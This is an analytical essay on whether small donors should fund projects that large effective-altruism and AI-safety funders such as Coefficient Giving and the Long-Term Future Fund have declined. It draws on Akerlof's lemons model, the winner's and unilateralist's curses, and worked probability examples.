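# Adverse selection in grantmaking: should small donors fund what large funders turned down?

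## Used cars, large funders and small donors

Adverse selection occurs when better-informed people have already picked from a pool of options, or decided what goes into it, so the available options are worse on average than an outsider would guess. The textbook cases are insurance and used cars, but the same problem can arise in charitable giving when a few professional funders review most of the projects in a field before the public does.

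Suppose a donor with $20,000 to give reads a persuasive appeal from an AI safety group with a sensible research plan, a credible team and a funding gap. The donor then learns that the large funders in AI safety are not funding the group. How much that should count against the group depends on the reason. Someone at a large funder may have studied the plan and thought it weak. Or they may have liked the plan but declined for another reason, for example a legal complication or a lack of money. Or nobody at any large funder may have read it. The donor can't easily tell these cases apart, because the group looks short of money in all three.

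### Who the funders are

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money or time, and then to do it. Much of their money goes to global health, farm animal welfare and preventing catastrophes, including ones that advanced AI might cause.

The largest funder in this field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that by the time it changed its name, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion. Good Ventures is still its main donor. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said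 that a little over $200 million of that came from other donors. It spent $168 million on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, according to its report *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) worked at a different scale, pooling donations and making small grants, many to individuals working on AI safety. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the 2026 announcement of its successor, reports that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. The LTFF's managers decided to close it in the summer of 2026.

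The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a procedure called the S-Process. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) describes a version in which evaluators rank projects by priority, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and in what proportions. Funders who want the same project split its cost according to how much each is giving away. This version runs on Lightcone Commons, a new shared platform that opened the procedure to more funders in 2026.

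Manifund has a simpler system, in which donors give a budget to a "regrantor", a person who makes grants on their own judgement. The site publishes each grant with the regrantor's reasons.

A new group rarely approaches just one of these. It might answer a call for proposals from Coefficient Giving, apply through the LTFF's open form (now run by its successor), enter a funding round and post a page on Manifund. When applicants had agreed to it, the LTFF's managers passed almost all of their applications to Lightcone Commons, which also takes applications from Manifund. So a group that wrote one application may have had several sets of readers.

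It may also have had none at the largest funder. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, lists three kinds of grant that the funder makes in AI safety: proposals that come in, renewals for past grantees, and new organisations that its staff help to create. Only the first is open to an unknown group, and the post describes staff time for investigating grants as limited.

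Funders' assessments are also not always independent of one another. Caleb Parikh of EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation, wrote in *EA Funds organisational update* (posted as calebp, 2023) that the LTFF's chair had also been working at Open Philanthropy for two years. Parikh thought some fund managers gave Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than they needed to. Rejections from both funders in those years were therefore somewhat weaker evidence than two independent rejections would have been.

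### The funding bar

A funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. Coefficient Giving states its bar for global health as a number, and its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a cut from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, a dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health programme, that means saving a year of healthy life for $100, compared with about $50 under the old bar. An unchanged programme that saves a year of healthy life for $70 would have failed in June and passed in August.

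AI safety has no such unit. For goals this hard to measure, Coefficient Giving relies more on qualitative comparison and on ranking grants against each other. There is still a bar, because funding stops somewhere down the list, but an outsider can't look it up.

Where a funder stops also depends on how much money it has. In August 2023 calebp estimated that the LTFF could spend $1 million a month on projects above its bar but would receive only about $360,000, including matching money from Open Philanthropy. That left a shortfall of about $640,000 a month for projects that the managers believed someone should fund. They expected to turn down some applicants who would have cleared the bar at other funders.

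The bar matters to the $20,000 donor because the effect of the gift depends on whether a large funder would have covered the group's budget anyway. If so, the donation changes nothing for the group, and its effect is whatever the large funder does with the $20,000 it saves. If nobody else would have paid, the donation funds research that would not otherwise exist. Donors who take this seriously therefore look for projects that nobody else will fund, and they should expect these to include projects that well-informed people considered and rejected.

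### Akerlof's used cars

The economist George Akerlof gave the standard account of adverse selection in a 1970 paper, "The Market for 'Lemons'" ("lemon" is American slang for a bad used car). In a simple example, the values sellers place on their cars are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, so there are as many $100 cars as $900 cars. Buyers value each car at 1.5 times what its owner does. If everyone could see the quality of each car, every car would sell. A car worth $600 to its owner, for instance, would be worth $900 to a buyer, so any price in between would suit them both.

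Now suppose that only the sellers can tell what a car is worth. Buyers have to offer the same price, p, for every car, and owners accept only if they value their car at less than p. The cars for sale are then worth between 0 and p to their owners, spread evenly, with an average of p/2. The average car is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, so at any price, buyers get cars worth on average three quarters of what they pay.

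At a price of $1,000, every car is for sale, and the average one is worth $750 to a buyer. If buyers offer $750, the owners of the best quarter keep their cars, and the average drops to $562.50. If buyers then offer $562.50, the average drops to about $422. At any price above zero, the average car for sale is worth less to a buyer than the price, so trade collapses, even though each car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

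The collapse depends on the numbers. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners do, every car would sell. Every car would also sell if the worst one were worth $500 to its owner instead of nothing, because buyers would willingly pay $1,000 for an average value of $1,125. Hidden quality ruins the market only when there are enough bad cars and the gains from trade are modest.

Small donors can make the same kind of inference as Akerlof's buyers. A car being for sale at a given price is evidence about its quality, and so is a project still needing the donor's $20,000, as Linch Zhang of EA Funds argued in a 2023 post. But charity differs from the used-car market in two ways. Akerlof's owners hold their good cars back, whereas a good research group will gladly take anyone's money, and its project leaves the pool because a large funder that is better at evaluating projects has already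 funded it. A small donor's caution also doesn't drive the remaining good projects away as a falling price drives away good cars, so nothing here pushes the value of the pool to zero.

### Can a small donor do as well as a large one?

People in effective altruism had by then spent years on a neighbouring question, which is whether small donors can do as much good per dollar as very large ones. Carl Shulman (2016), in *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*, argued that they can do at least as well. (Shulman disclosed significant consulting work for Open Philanthropy.)

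Part of the case is the donor lottery, in which a donor who would have given $1,000 directly instead buys a 1 in 100 chance of deciding where $100,000 goes. The expected amount given is the same, but the donor needs to do serious research only after winning, which cuts the expected research effort per dollar by over 99%.

The other part is what Shulman calls getting "funged", from "fungible". The donor gives to something that Open Philanthropy is already funding, then asks Open Philanthropy to reduce its own grant by the same amount. Open Philanthropy then has that much more to spend, so the gift does as much good per dollar as Open Philanthropy's marginal dollar. Any donor can do at least this well without judging any projects.

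Doing better than a large funder's last dollar is harder, though Shulman thought it possible. Last dollars go to weaker opportunities than earlier ones. If a field has logarithmic returns, an extra dollar does a tenth as much good once funding has grown tenfold, so early donors can do very well. But Shulman said there has to be some explanation for why large donors haven't already taken the opportunity. Possible explanations in the post include controversies that would hurt a big organisation more than a small one, the problems of a charity depending on a single funder, differences in values, and a shortage of staff time. Shulman estimated that Open Philanthropy was allocating well over $1,000 for every hour its staff worked.

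The best example in the post is a donor-advised fund that Nick Beckstead had run with an anonymous donor since 2012. It backed effective altruism organisations and AI risk work years before Open Philanthropy did. In 2015 Open Philanthropy explained why it had stayed out of funding effective altruism organisations. Its reasons were mostly staff time, the grantees' independence and the awkwardness of explaining where it agreed and disagreed with the movement. It also thought the opportunities weren't outstanding enough to outweigh these concerns. So it had declined largely for reasons other than merit. Once Open Philanthropy entered, Beckstead found it harder to find projects as promising and neglected as before. That is one person's impression, but it is what one would expect if a large funder were taking the good projects first.

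In *Despite billions of extra funding* (2021), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that funders had committed about $50 billion, far more than five years earlier. He was writing for people who had begun to wonder whether their donations made any difference. His central example is a $1,000 gift to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which had recently received $11 million from Open Philanthropy. Either the center has $1,000 more to spend, which should do about as much good as the last $1,000 of Open Philanthropy's grant, or Open Philanthropy gives the center $1,000 less next time and spends it elsewhere. In both cases, the gift does about as much good as a marginal grant by Open Philanthropy.

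Todd also listed cases where small donors might do better than that, such as political campaigns that can't take more than $5,000 from one person, grants too small to be worth a foundation's time, and people the donor knows but the foundations don't. But Todd wrote that many organisations with apparent funding gaps "have already been considered and rejected by the large grantmakers". Todd took this as a reason to expect that beating the large funders would take work, and didn't say how strong a reason it was.

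A "red team" reply, a deliberate attempt to find flaws in an argument, appeared the next day with two default questions for any small donor: If Open Philanthropy isn't funding this, why think it's a good idea? And if it is, why add more? The second question challenges the case for funging, because freed money does good only if the funder spends it, and by Todd's own estimate the movement was giving away about 1% of its capital a year. If Open Philanthropy was short of research rather than cash, another $1,000 would go unspent.

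Todd answered in the comments with a toy model in which donors who care about the long-run future hold $10 billion. The first billion spent does 1,000 units of good per dollar, and the next ten billion does 100 units per dollar. Another $1 million from small donors would do 100 units per dollar, the same as the large donors' last dollars, though less than their average of 190. More money slightly lowers the bar for funding over several years, and everything above the bar still gets funded.

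Whether Todd or the red team was right about funging depends on how quickly large funders spend their money, and the evidence since then is mixed. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, describes Good Ventures as pressing to spend faster, which supports Todd's view, at least in global health. In AI safety, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* supports the red team. It reports that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

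The red team's first question is the one the $20,000 donor faces, and the exchange made little progress on it. The red team treated "not funded by Open Philanthropy" as always meaning the same thing, except when a project was too small or too embarrassing for a foundation. Todd replied that a project can fall below Open Philanthropy's bar and still be well worth funding. The example was CEPI, a large vaccine programme, which Todd thought Open Philanthropy was passing over because it expected to find opportunities 10 to 100 times better in the coming years. But a donor who can match the value of Open Philanthropy's marginal dollar just by sending an email should not settle for a tenth of that value. Neither the red team nor Todd, nor Shulman before them, estimated how often a large funder that rejects a project has found a real flaw in it, or how many of the groups now asking for money have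 ever had a large funder look at them.

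## Why an unfunded project may be worse than it looks

Whether a missing grant should worry the $20,000 donor depends on four premises:

1. Large funders have probably evaluated the project.
2. They know things about it that the donor doesn't.
3. Their decisions track quality.
4. The donor can't see their reasons.

If all four are true, the donor should think less of the project than its appeal suggests. The funders' decisions can track quality even if they make many mistakes, as long as they are more likely to reject a bad project than a good one. But the donor must not know the funders' reasons, because a donor who knew them would weigh those instead and learn little more from the rejection itself.

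The argument applies to *refused* projects, which a large funder evaluated and declined for whatever reason, but not to *unseen* projects, which no large funder has evaluated. If a donor knows only that a project is unfunded, the strength of the argument depends largely on how likely it is that a large funder evaluated the project.

### What one funder knew

Most of the public evidence comes from Linch Zhang's August 2023 post, *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch 2023). Longtermist grantmaking aims to improve the long-run future. Linch wrote the post as a volunteer and sometimes contractor for the LTFF, and described several rejections with details changed to hide the applicants' identities. Many of these projects later got money from other grantmakers or private donors.

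When a donor hears of an unfunded project through the usual effective altruism channels, Linch thought there was "a decently high likelihood" that other grantmakers had already evaluated and declined it. Projects that a donor hears of through very private networks are less likely to have applied anywhere. Linch gave no figure, and grantmakers are not well placed to estimate one because they don't see the people who never apply.

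The evidence that funders know more than donors is much more concrete. The LTFF had sometimes asked an expert about an application. One academic wanted money for safety research in a subject none of the fund's managers knew. Linch found a respected scientist in an adjacent field, who said the supposedly new line of research was common in that field. Another applicant wanted to re-evaluate AI safety from the perspective of an academic field with few people in AI safety. An acquaintance from that general field said the applicant's published work lacked rigour by the field's own standards.

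In other cases the LTFF had funded the applicant before. One earlier grant had produced no results, not even negative ones, and no explanation. Other applicants had produced work that the managers found mediocre, which Linch thought was perhaps the most common reason for rejection on the list.

Some of the LTFF's information concerned applicants' competence or conduct. Another funder told Linch about serious doubts over a project leader's professional competence, in a field that Linch called "quite sensitive". In another case, a fellow manager had heard rumours about an applicant. Linch investigated and decided not to recommend a grant. Linch says such an investigation might find, for example, credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or broken contracts.

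A donor would find none of this in an appeal, which mostly describes a plan. Linch's earlier post, *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), reports that when grantmakers seriously consider a project and then reject it, the reason is usually the applicant or their fit with the project. One rejection in the 2023 post was instead based on the application itself, which was full of buzzwords and came with a few endorsements. After a careful reading, the managers couldn't see how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. A patient donor with some technical knowledge could have reached the same view from the same document.

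There is less evidence that the decisions reflect the quality of the projects. Linch doesn't say how the refused projects turned out, and chose the examples partly because they were interesting or involved possible harm, so they may not be typical. The 2022 post describes LTFF managers as very part-time and says that most grantmakers don't, and shouldn't, spend long on any one application. Linch defends this by arguing that good and bad applications are mostly easy to recognise, and that further study would show most of the close ones to be slightly above or slightly below the bar. If that is right, the good projects that funders refuse are mostly only slightly above the bar, and refusing them does little damage. But this is a grantmaker's own impression, and a grantmaker who reads quickly could also badly misjudge an unusual project.

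Linch gave several reasons for keeping rejections private. An assessment may contain information that the fund isn't free to share. Writing it up takes time, may be politically unwise and can look like "punching down". Other funders could give a subjective judgement too much weight once it is published, and copy it. Fear of public criticism could also put promising people off applying.

Asking the applicant may not help much either. In the comments, Linch said that the LTFF doesn't give applicants this much detail in most cases like these, and recalled writing fairly elaborate feedback for one of them but not sending it, on advice. Funders do share some of this information with each other. By August 2023, the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes semi-systematically for about a year, but small donors weren't included.

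Several donors told a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) that they had funded projects because they were confident that the LTFF would, and they could do it faster. The manager looked into these grants and found that the LTFF had already rejected several of the projects, and doubted that some of the others would have met its standard for funding. Funding platforms don't always check with other funders either. Austin Chen of Manifund commented that it had consulted the LTFF or Lightspeed, another funder, on only 2 of its roughly 20 grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them.

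### A hundred projects

How much should a refusal lower a donor's opinion? Suppose that 100 projects apply to a large funder and 30 of them are good, in the sense that they deserve a grant at the funder's bar. The funder pays for 70% of the good projects and 10% of the bad ones. (These numbers are invented. Nobody has published real ones.)

| | Applied | Funded | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30 | 21 | 9 |
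| Bad | 70 | 7 | 63 |
| Total | 100 | 28 | 72 |
| Share that are good | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |

A donor who knows only that a project applied should give it a 30% chance of being good. If the donor then learns that the funder refused it, they should lower the estimate to 9 in 72, or 12.5%.

The calculation is easier to reuse in odds. The funder refuses 30% of good projects and 90% of bad ones, so a bad project is three times as likely to be refused as a good one. A refusal therefore divides the odds that a project is good by three, in this case from 3 to 7 down to 1 to 7. A donor who starts with different odds should still divide them by three.

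Now suppose the donor reads all 72 refused applications and judges them as well as the funder did, picking 70% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, with mistakes unrelated to the funder's. The donor would pick, on average, 6.3 good projects and 6.3 bad ones. Only 50% of the donor's grants would be good, compared with 75% of the funder's, because the donor chose second.

### When other buyers know more

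In Akerlof's market, the seller knows the most. This is partly true of grant applicants, who know whether they faked their data. But they don't know what an outside expert said about them or how their plan compares with the other applications. The large funder, which is another potential buyer, knows both.

Finance has closer parallels. *IPO Underpricing* (Ljungqvist, 2004) describes a model by Kevin Rock in which some investors know what a company's new shares are worth and others don't. Informed investors bid only when the shares are underpriced. Uninformed investors bid for everything, so they get all the shares they want in the bad offerings and only some of what they want in the good ones. Singapore used to allocate oversubscribed offerings by random ballot, which let Koh and Walter measure the effect. Across 66 offerings, the average initial return was 27%, but it fell to 1% after they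 adjusted for the chance of getting shares.

Banks have the same problem with borrowers. *The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer, 1997) models a market where people whom one bank turns down apply to the next, which can't distinguish them from first-time applicants. In the model, every bank accepts a larger share of the good borrowers than of the bad ones, so each round of rejected applicants is worse than the last. New banks face the worst applicants, because they also get a backlog of people whom the established banks have rejected. A donor who has just started giving to AI safety may be in much the same position.

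Lenders who can see earlier rejections respond to them differently depending on the applicant. Albertazzi, Bottero and Sene found that among borrowers who kept looking after a rejection, past rejections were associated with a higher chance of getting a loan on average, but a lower chance for "opaque" applicants, about whom lenders can find out little. A new research group with nothing published looks more like an opaque applicant.

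Investors and lenders can protect themselves through the price. In Rock's model, companies have to sell their shares at a discount, or uninformed investors will stop bidding. Banks protect themselves by charging more interest. Texas McCombs' *More Banks Mean Higher Costs for Borrowers* describes a study of more than 20,000 US business loans, in which interest rates were 0.07 percentage points higher for every six additional banks in a county. Its explanation is that where there are more banks, a lender has more reason to fear that another bank has already turned the borrower down.

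Donations have no such adjustment. A group that three funders have refused still needs $20,000 for the same work and can't offer the fourth donor more impact per dollar to make up for the risk, so the donor can respond only by being choosier.

### The winner's curse

*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026), a post of advice for new grantmakers by a member of a team that recommends donations, describes adverse selection as mostly a matter of the winner's curse. The term comes from auctions, where each bidder has only a partial idea of what the item is worth and the most overoptimistic one wins (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). Suppose a box of old records is worth $100, and five dealers value it at $70, $85, $100, $115 and $130. Their average estimate is right, but if they all bid what they think it's worth, the dealer who guessed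 $130 wins and overpays.

A donor is in the winning dealer's position whenever a project would go unfunded without their gift. Stein-Perlman argues that if other people could have funded the project, the donor's money matters only when none of them wanted to. Their decision is evidence against the project to the extent that they knew something the donor doesn't. So the donor should ask what the project is worth *given that everyone else declined to fund it*. Careful bidders make the same correction when they bid what an item would be worth to them if their bid turned out to be the highest.

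This fits grantmaking better than the used-car example does, because rival buyers hold the information. Donors can also apply it without knowing of any particular rejection. But it applies only if other funders have looked at the project, since those who never heard of it haven't judged it. According to the post, many of its points are a priori and don't come from experience.

A later version of the post adds an effect that doesn't depend on other funders, so it applies equally to projects they turned down and projects they never saw. If a donor picks a project because it looks great, it is probably worse than it looks, and the noisier the donor's judgement, the bigger the gap. Stein-Perlman takes this from Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* (2023), which begins with 2,000 simulated points. Each has a true value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation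 1, and a measured value, which is the true value plus random error with the same spread. Here the best estimate of the true value is half the measured one, so a project that scores 2 is worth 1 on average.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859, Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, thinking they would do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this as an example of the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, so harmful things happen too often even if they all mean well.

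In one model, each person estimates the value of an initiative, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1, one person acting alone goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and about 82% with ten.

Bostrom and colleagues distinguish the two curses by motive. Bidders at an auction want a bargain for themselves, whereas the unilateralist is trying to serve the common good. Since donors are all trying to do good, it is more useful to distinguish the curses by what happens if the donor is wrong. Under the winner's curse, the donor wastes money, as when a donor gives $20,000 to the applicant whose last grant produced nothing and nothing comes of this one either. Under the unilateralist's curse, the project may harm other people, and the harm could be far greater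 than the loss of $20,000. A donor risks this by backing the project leader of doubtful competence in a sensitive field. Even if ten funders have carefully considered such a project and refused, it goes ahead once an eleventh agrees to fund it.

People disagree about how much this should worry donors. Chen compared funding projects like these to investing in very young companies, where one enormous success makes up for 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman replied that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a grant can do damage, for example by funding outreach by someone combative and unconvincing. Chen answered with two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing, so funding everything produces +600. In the second, two are worth +1,000 each, three are worth −1,000 each and the rest are worth nothing,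 so funding everything produces −1,000 and careful screening is well worth the effort. Chen's intuition was that the first set is closer to reality, but neither Chen nor Kaufman had data.

Armstrong thinks society already catches many mistakes of this kind. A researcher who proposes a promising drug molecule with possible side effects can rely on years of later testing to stop it if necessary. The curse matters most where such safeguards are missing. Armstrong's examples are rare catastrophes, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. Longtermist funders do much of their work in these areas.

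### Worse than what?

The four premises directly support only the conclusion that the project is worse than it looks, not that it is worse than average or not worth funding. Whatever the donor thought of the project before, they should now think less of it.

The average refused project is worse than the average applicant, but donors don't choose refused projects at random. Suppose a donor approves 80% of the good projects they read about and 16% of the bad ones. An approved project has a 68% chance of being good if the donor knows nothing about any refusal. If the donor knows that a funder refused it, the chance falls to 42%, which is still better than the 30% for applicants in general. For a less discerning donor, who approves 60% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, the chance would fall from 46% to 22%. The refusal counts against a project by three to one, so to end up above the average,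 the donor needs evidence that favours the project by more than three to one and that the funder hasn't already taken into account.

Whether the project is worth funding depends on how much good the donor's best alternative would do. If bad projects achieve nothing, a project with a 30% chance of being good is worth funding only if a good one does at least 3.3 times as much good per dollar as the alternative. At a 12.5% chance, it has to do 8 times as much. Gaps that large do exist. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* quotes another grantmaker's view that the top tenth of grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the bottom tenth. But if the good projects that funders reject are mostly close to the bar, the nine good projects among the 72 are only a little better than the bar, and almost none will be eight times as good as a decent alternative. To justify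 funding one, the donor would have to believe that funders sometimes miss outstanding projects too.

The alternative can be as good as a large funder's marginal dollar if the donor uses Shulman's funging method. A project that falls below that funder's bar on its merits is then worse than the alternative, provided that the funder judged it correctly and shares the donor's values. Stein-Perlman's follow-up post, *Stop asking “how good is this” to decide between donation opportunities*, makes a similar point about the team's recommendations. The team will make sure that any opportunity well above its bar gets funded with or without a particular donor, so all of its recommendations are usually worth the same at the margin. The exceptions include capped political donations and opportunities so urgent, sensitive or weird that the team isn't sure it can fill their funding gaps.

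## When a rejection says little about a project

The 12.5% chance that a refused project is good came from an example in which one funder read all 100 applications and judged each on its merits. Real funders leave many projects unread, sometimes copy one another, and turn down work they like.

### Projects that nobody read

In April 2024 Open Philanthropy was warning applicants on its website that it expected to fund very few unsolicited proposals, had no formal process for accepting them and might not reply. By 2026 it had been renamed Coefficient Giving and had far more money, but it said in a hiring announcement that it had more promising opportunities than it could evaluate and act on. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it had also closed a call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time helping to create new organisations.

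Suppose the funder in the example reads only half of the 100 projects, chosen at random. On average, it reads 15 good ones and 35 bad ones, and funds 10.5 of the good and 3.5 of the bad. Of the 86 unfunded projects, 19.5 are good, or 22.7%. The table gives the results for other shares of projects read.

| Share of projects the funder read | Chance that an unfunded project is good |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
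| A quarter | 26.6% |
| Half | 22.7% |
| Three quarters | 18.0% |
| All | 12.5% |

These figures apply to a donor who knows only that a project has no money. If the donor learns that the funder did read it, the chance returns to 12.5%, regardless of the share.

Funders don't choose what to read at random, though. Open Philanthropy expected to find most of its grants through its own searching and networking, which presumably turned up good projects more often than bad ones. If the funder in the example reads 20 of the 30 good projects and 30 of the 70 bad ones, 10 of the 50 unread projects are good. That is 20%, compared with 30% of all the projects, so even an unread project is somewhat less likely to be good than the average one.

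Other funders read far more of the proposals they receive. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) assigned each application to a fund manager. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it received 878 applications and funded 263, or 30%, which is close to the 28% in the invented example. The LTFF may have considered a project that Coefficient Giving has never heard of.

People disagree about how short of staff Coefficient Giving is. Commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Marcus Abramovitch estimated that the field has about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. Many of those workers are at companies or in government and need no grant. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio leaves out people who would join the field if someone paid them. Much staff time also goes into starting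 new groups and advising existing ones. Abramovitch wasn't convinced. But even if Abramovitch is right that the field has enough grantmakers, that doesn't help an unknown applicant while those grantmakers are busy with other work.

The writer Scott Alexander, who sometimes makes grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had a different doubt. Alexander named five organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million, and couldn't see why they still had funding gaps if Coefficient Giving had money it was struggling to spend. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the post, gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving thinks well of might still be short:

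- It wants a wider mix of funders, and other people's money is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear the bar.
- It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and staff can't recheck every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in the queue for a renewal or a larger grant.

Only the second is a judgement on what the money would achieve. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year. So a group's funding gap doesn't show that a large funder turned the group down. But Muehlhauser added that for some recent Survival and Flourishing Fund grantees, "I know of specific information that makes me bearish". A small donor couldn't tell which grantees those were from their funding gaps alone.

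### Several refusals, one judgement

A second refusal should lower the donor's estimate of a project further if the second funder judged it independently. An equally accurate funder that independently judges the 9 good and 63 bad projects left by the first refuses 2.7 of the good ones and 56.7 of the bad ones, so the chance that a twice-refused project is good falls to about 4.5%. If the second funder copies the first, it refuses all 72 and the chance stays at 12.5%. If it copies half the time and judges independently the other half, the chance falls to 8.9%.

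Some funders seem to copy each other's decisions. Dawn Drescher, a co-founder of the funding platform AI Safety Impact Markets, wrote under Linch's post that some funders reason that if a project is the LTFF's kind of thing and the LTFF hasn't funded it, something is probably wrong with it. These funders don't know whether the LTFF ever saw the project. Several of them could turn it down without anyone having read its plan, and to a small donor those rejections would look like strong evidence against it.

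Funders can also make the same mistake without copying each other, because they ask the same experts or share an outlook. Linch thought that well-coordinated grantmakers might be more prone to this, and that a network of independent funders would be less likely to overlook unusual but great projects.

The 4.5% would be a better guide if funders shared facts but not verdicts. In the comments, a user called Yellow objected that one acquaintance's opinion of an applicant could spread privately among funders who should be deciding independently. Linch agreed in part, and would not tell another funder that a proposal had missed a funder's bar, or share an opinion of published work that the other funder could read. Linch would share an outside expert's comments on the applicant's work, judgements of unpublished work, and the results of an investigation into someone's conduct. Yellow's objection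 also applies to the expert's comments, because two funders who consult the same expert are relying on a single opinion.

In the same thread, Michael Dickens suggested deferring more to other evaluators when most of them do their own research, and doing more of your own when they mostly defer to each other. Dickens thought evaluators in effective altruism might mostly do their own research, while venture capitalists might mostly defer, since most seem to want someone else to have invested in a start-up first.

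Niki Kotsenko connected this to a 1980 paper by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. If market prices already reflected everything anyone knew, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would stop reflecting what it finds. The market can settle only where prices are partly informative and the people who do the research earn something from it. Similarly, if every funder trusted the first one's refusal, nobody would look at the project again, a tenth refusal would add no information, and a fresh look would be valuable. But a trader keeps the profit from research, while a donor who finds an overlooked project gets only a better use for the gift, and a few weeks of research is a lot of work for a gift of $20,000. So there is probably less checking than there should be.

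Dickens's rule is hard for small donors to apply because they don't know how much funders defer to one another. The LTFF's ties to Open Philanthropy suggest that there was some deference between those two, at least in 2023. If one funder read a project and refused it on its merits, the chance is only 12.5%, even if all the others just copied that decision.

### Refused for other reasons

In 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor, stopped funding several areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual giving, including the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. It also decided against funding research on whether digital minds could matter morally, a new area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. Good Ventures wrote that its leaders were stretched too thin and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It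 thought it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good, and hoped other donors would take on some of them.

A funder would probably write something kind about the grantees it was dropping, whatever it thought of them. But Good Ventures dropped whole lines of work at once, so its decision can't have depended on the quality of each group. These groups had also won grants before. In the example, 75% of funded projects are good, and an exit like this gives a donor no reason to lower that figure. A donor might still learn something about the area. Good Ventures wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt "more bought in" on, which suggests some doubt about the ones it left. That doubt should matter to a donor who is undecided about shrimp, but hardly at all to one who has already thought the question through.

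By October 2025, Good Ventures had changed its mind about some of this. It was open to funding work on digital minds again, and to considering a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. A digital minds research group could have submitted the same proposal in 2024 and 2026 and received different answers.

Funders also turn down projects they would like to support when they don't have enough money. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average score passed a threshold. The threshold was 2.5 until July 2023, and in August the fund reported that it had risen to 2.9 because donations were low. An application that scored 2.7 would have passed in July and failed a month later. To show donors what their donations might fund, it published fictionalised applications at different levels. Those that would have passed the old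 threshold included $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts about AI into Spanish, and $75,000 for a recent machine learning graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations.

In November 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) described some of the most promising applications it had refused for lack of money. One came from a former academic with several papers in prominent journals, who wanted $25,000 to study how well Australia would cope after a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. *The grant decision boundary*, a later LTFF post, lists applications that were narrowly accepted together with ones that were narrowly refused.

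Suppose the funder in the example likes 28 projects, as before, but can afford only 14 of them. If it picks the 14 at random, 75% of the 14 it leaves out are good, compared with 12.5% of the 72 it didn't like. (If it funds its favourites first, the ones left out are a little worse.) A donor who could identify those 14 would do as well as the funder. Otherwise, the donor is choosing from 86 rejected projects, of which 22.7% are good, the same share as if the funder had read only half the applications.

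Kotsenko sorted refusals into four kinds: the applicant was bad, the proposal was bad, the project didn't suit that funder, or the money ran out. He asked whether anyone knew the proportions, but nobody in the thread supplied any. A refusal would be a very strong warning if all refusals were of the first kind, and no warning if all were of the last. A bad proposal may also have improved since. Linch wrote that the LTFF and other funders refuse projects mainly because they don't expect the results to justify the cost. That cutoff moves with the budget, so they would have funded some of those projects in a year when they had more money. However, the LTFF was asking for donations when it published its lists, and it chose the November examples from its best refusals. The shortage of money was also in 2023. In 2026 Coefficient Giving is short of staff instead, so it probably turns away few projects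 that it has studied and liked.

Funders can also be wrong. Linch once had concerns about an applicant's history and began to look into them, then learned that another grantmaker had already funded the person, apparently without the same checks. Linch later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the concerns had come true. This is one case, and the LTFF hadn't yet turned the applicant down. But Linch could find out only because someone else had funded the person. When every funder is equally cautious, the project doesn't happen and nobody learns that the caution was misplaced, so funders probably hear about too few of these mistakes.

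### What happened to rejected applicants elsewhere

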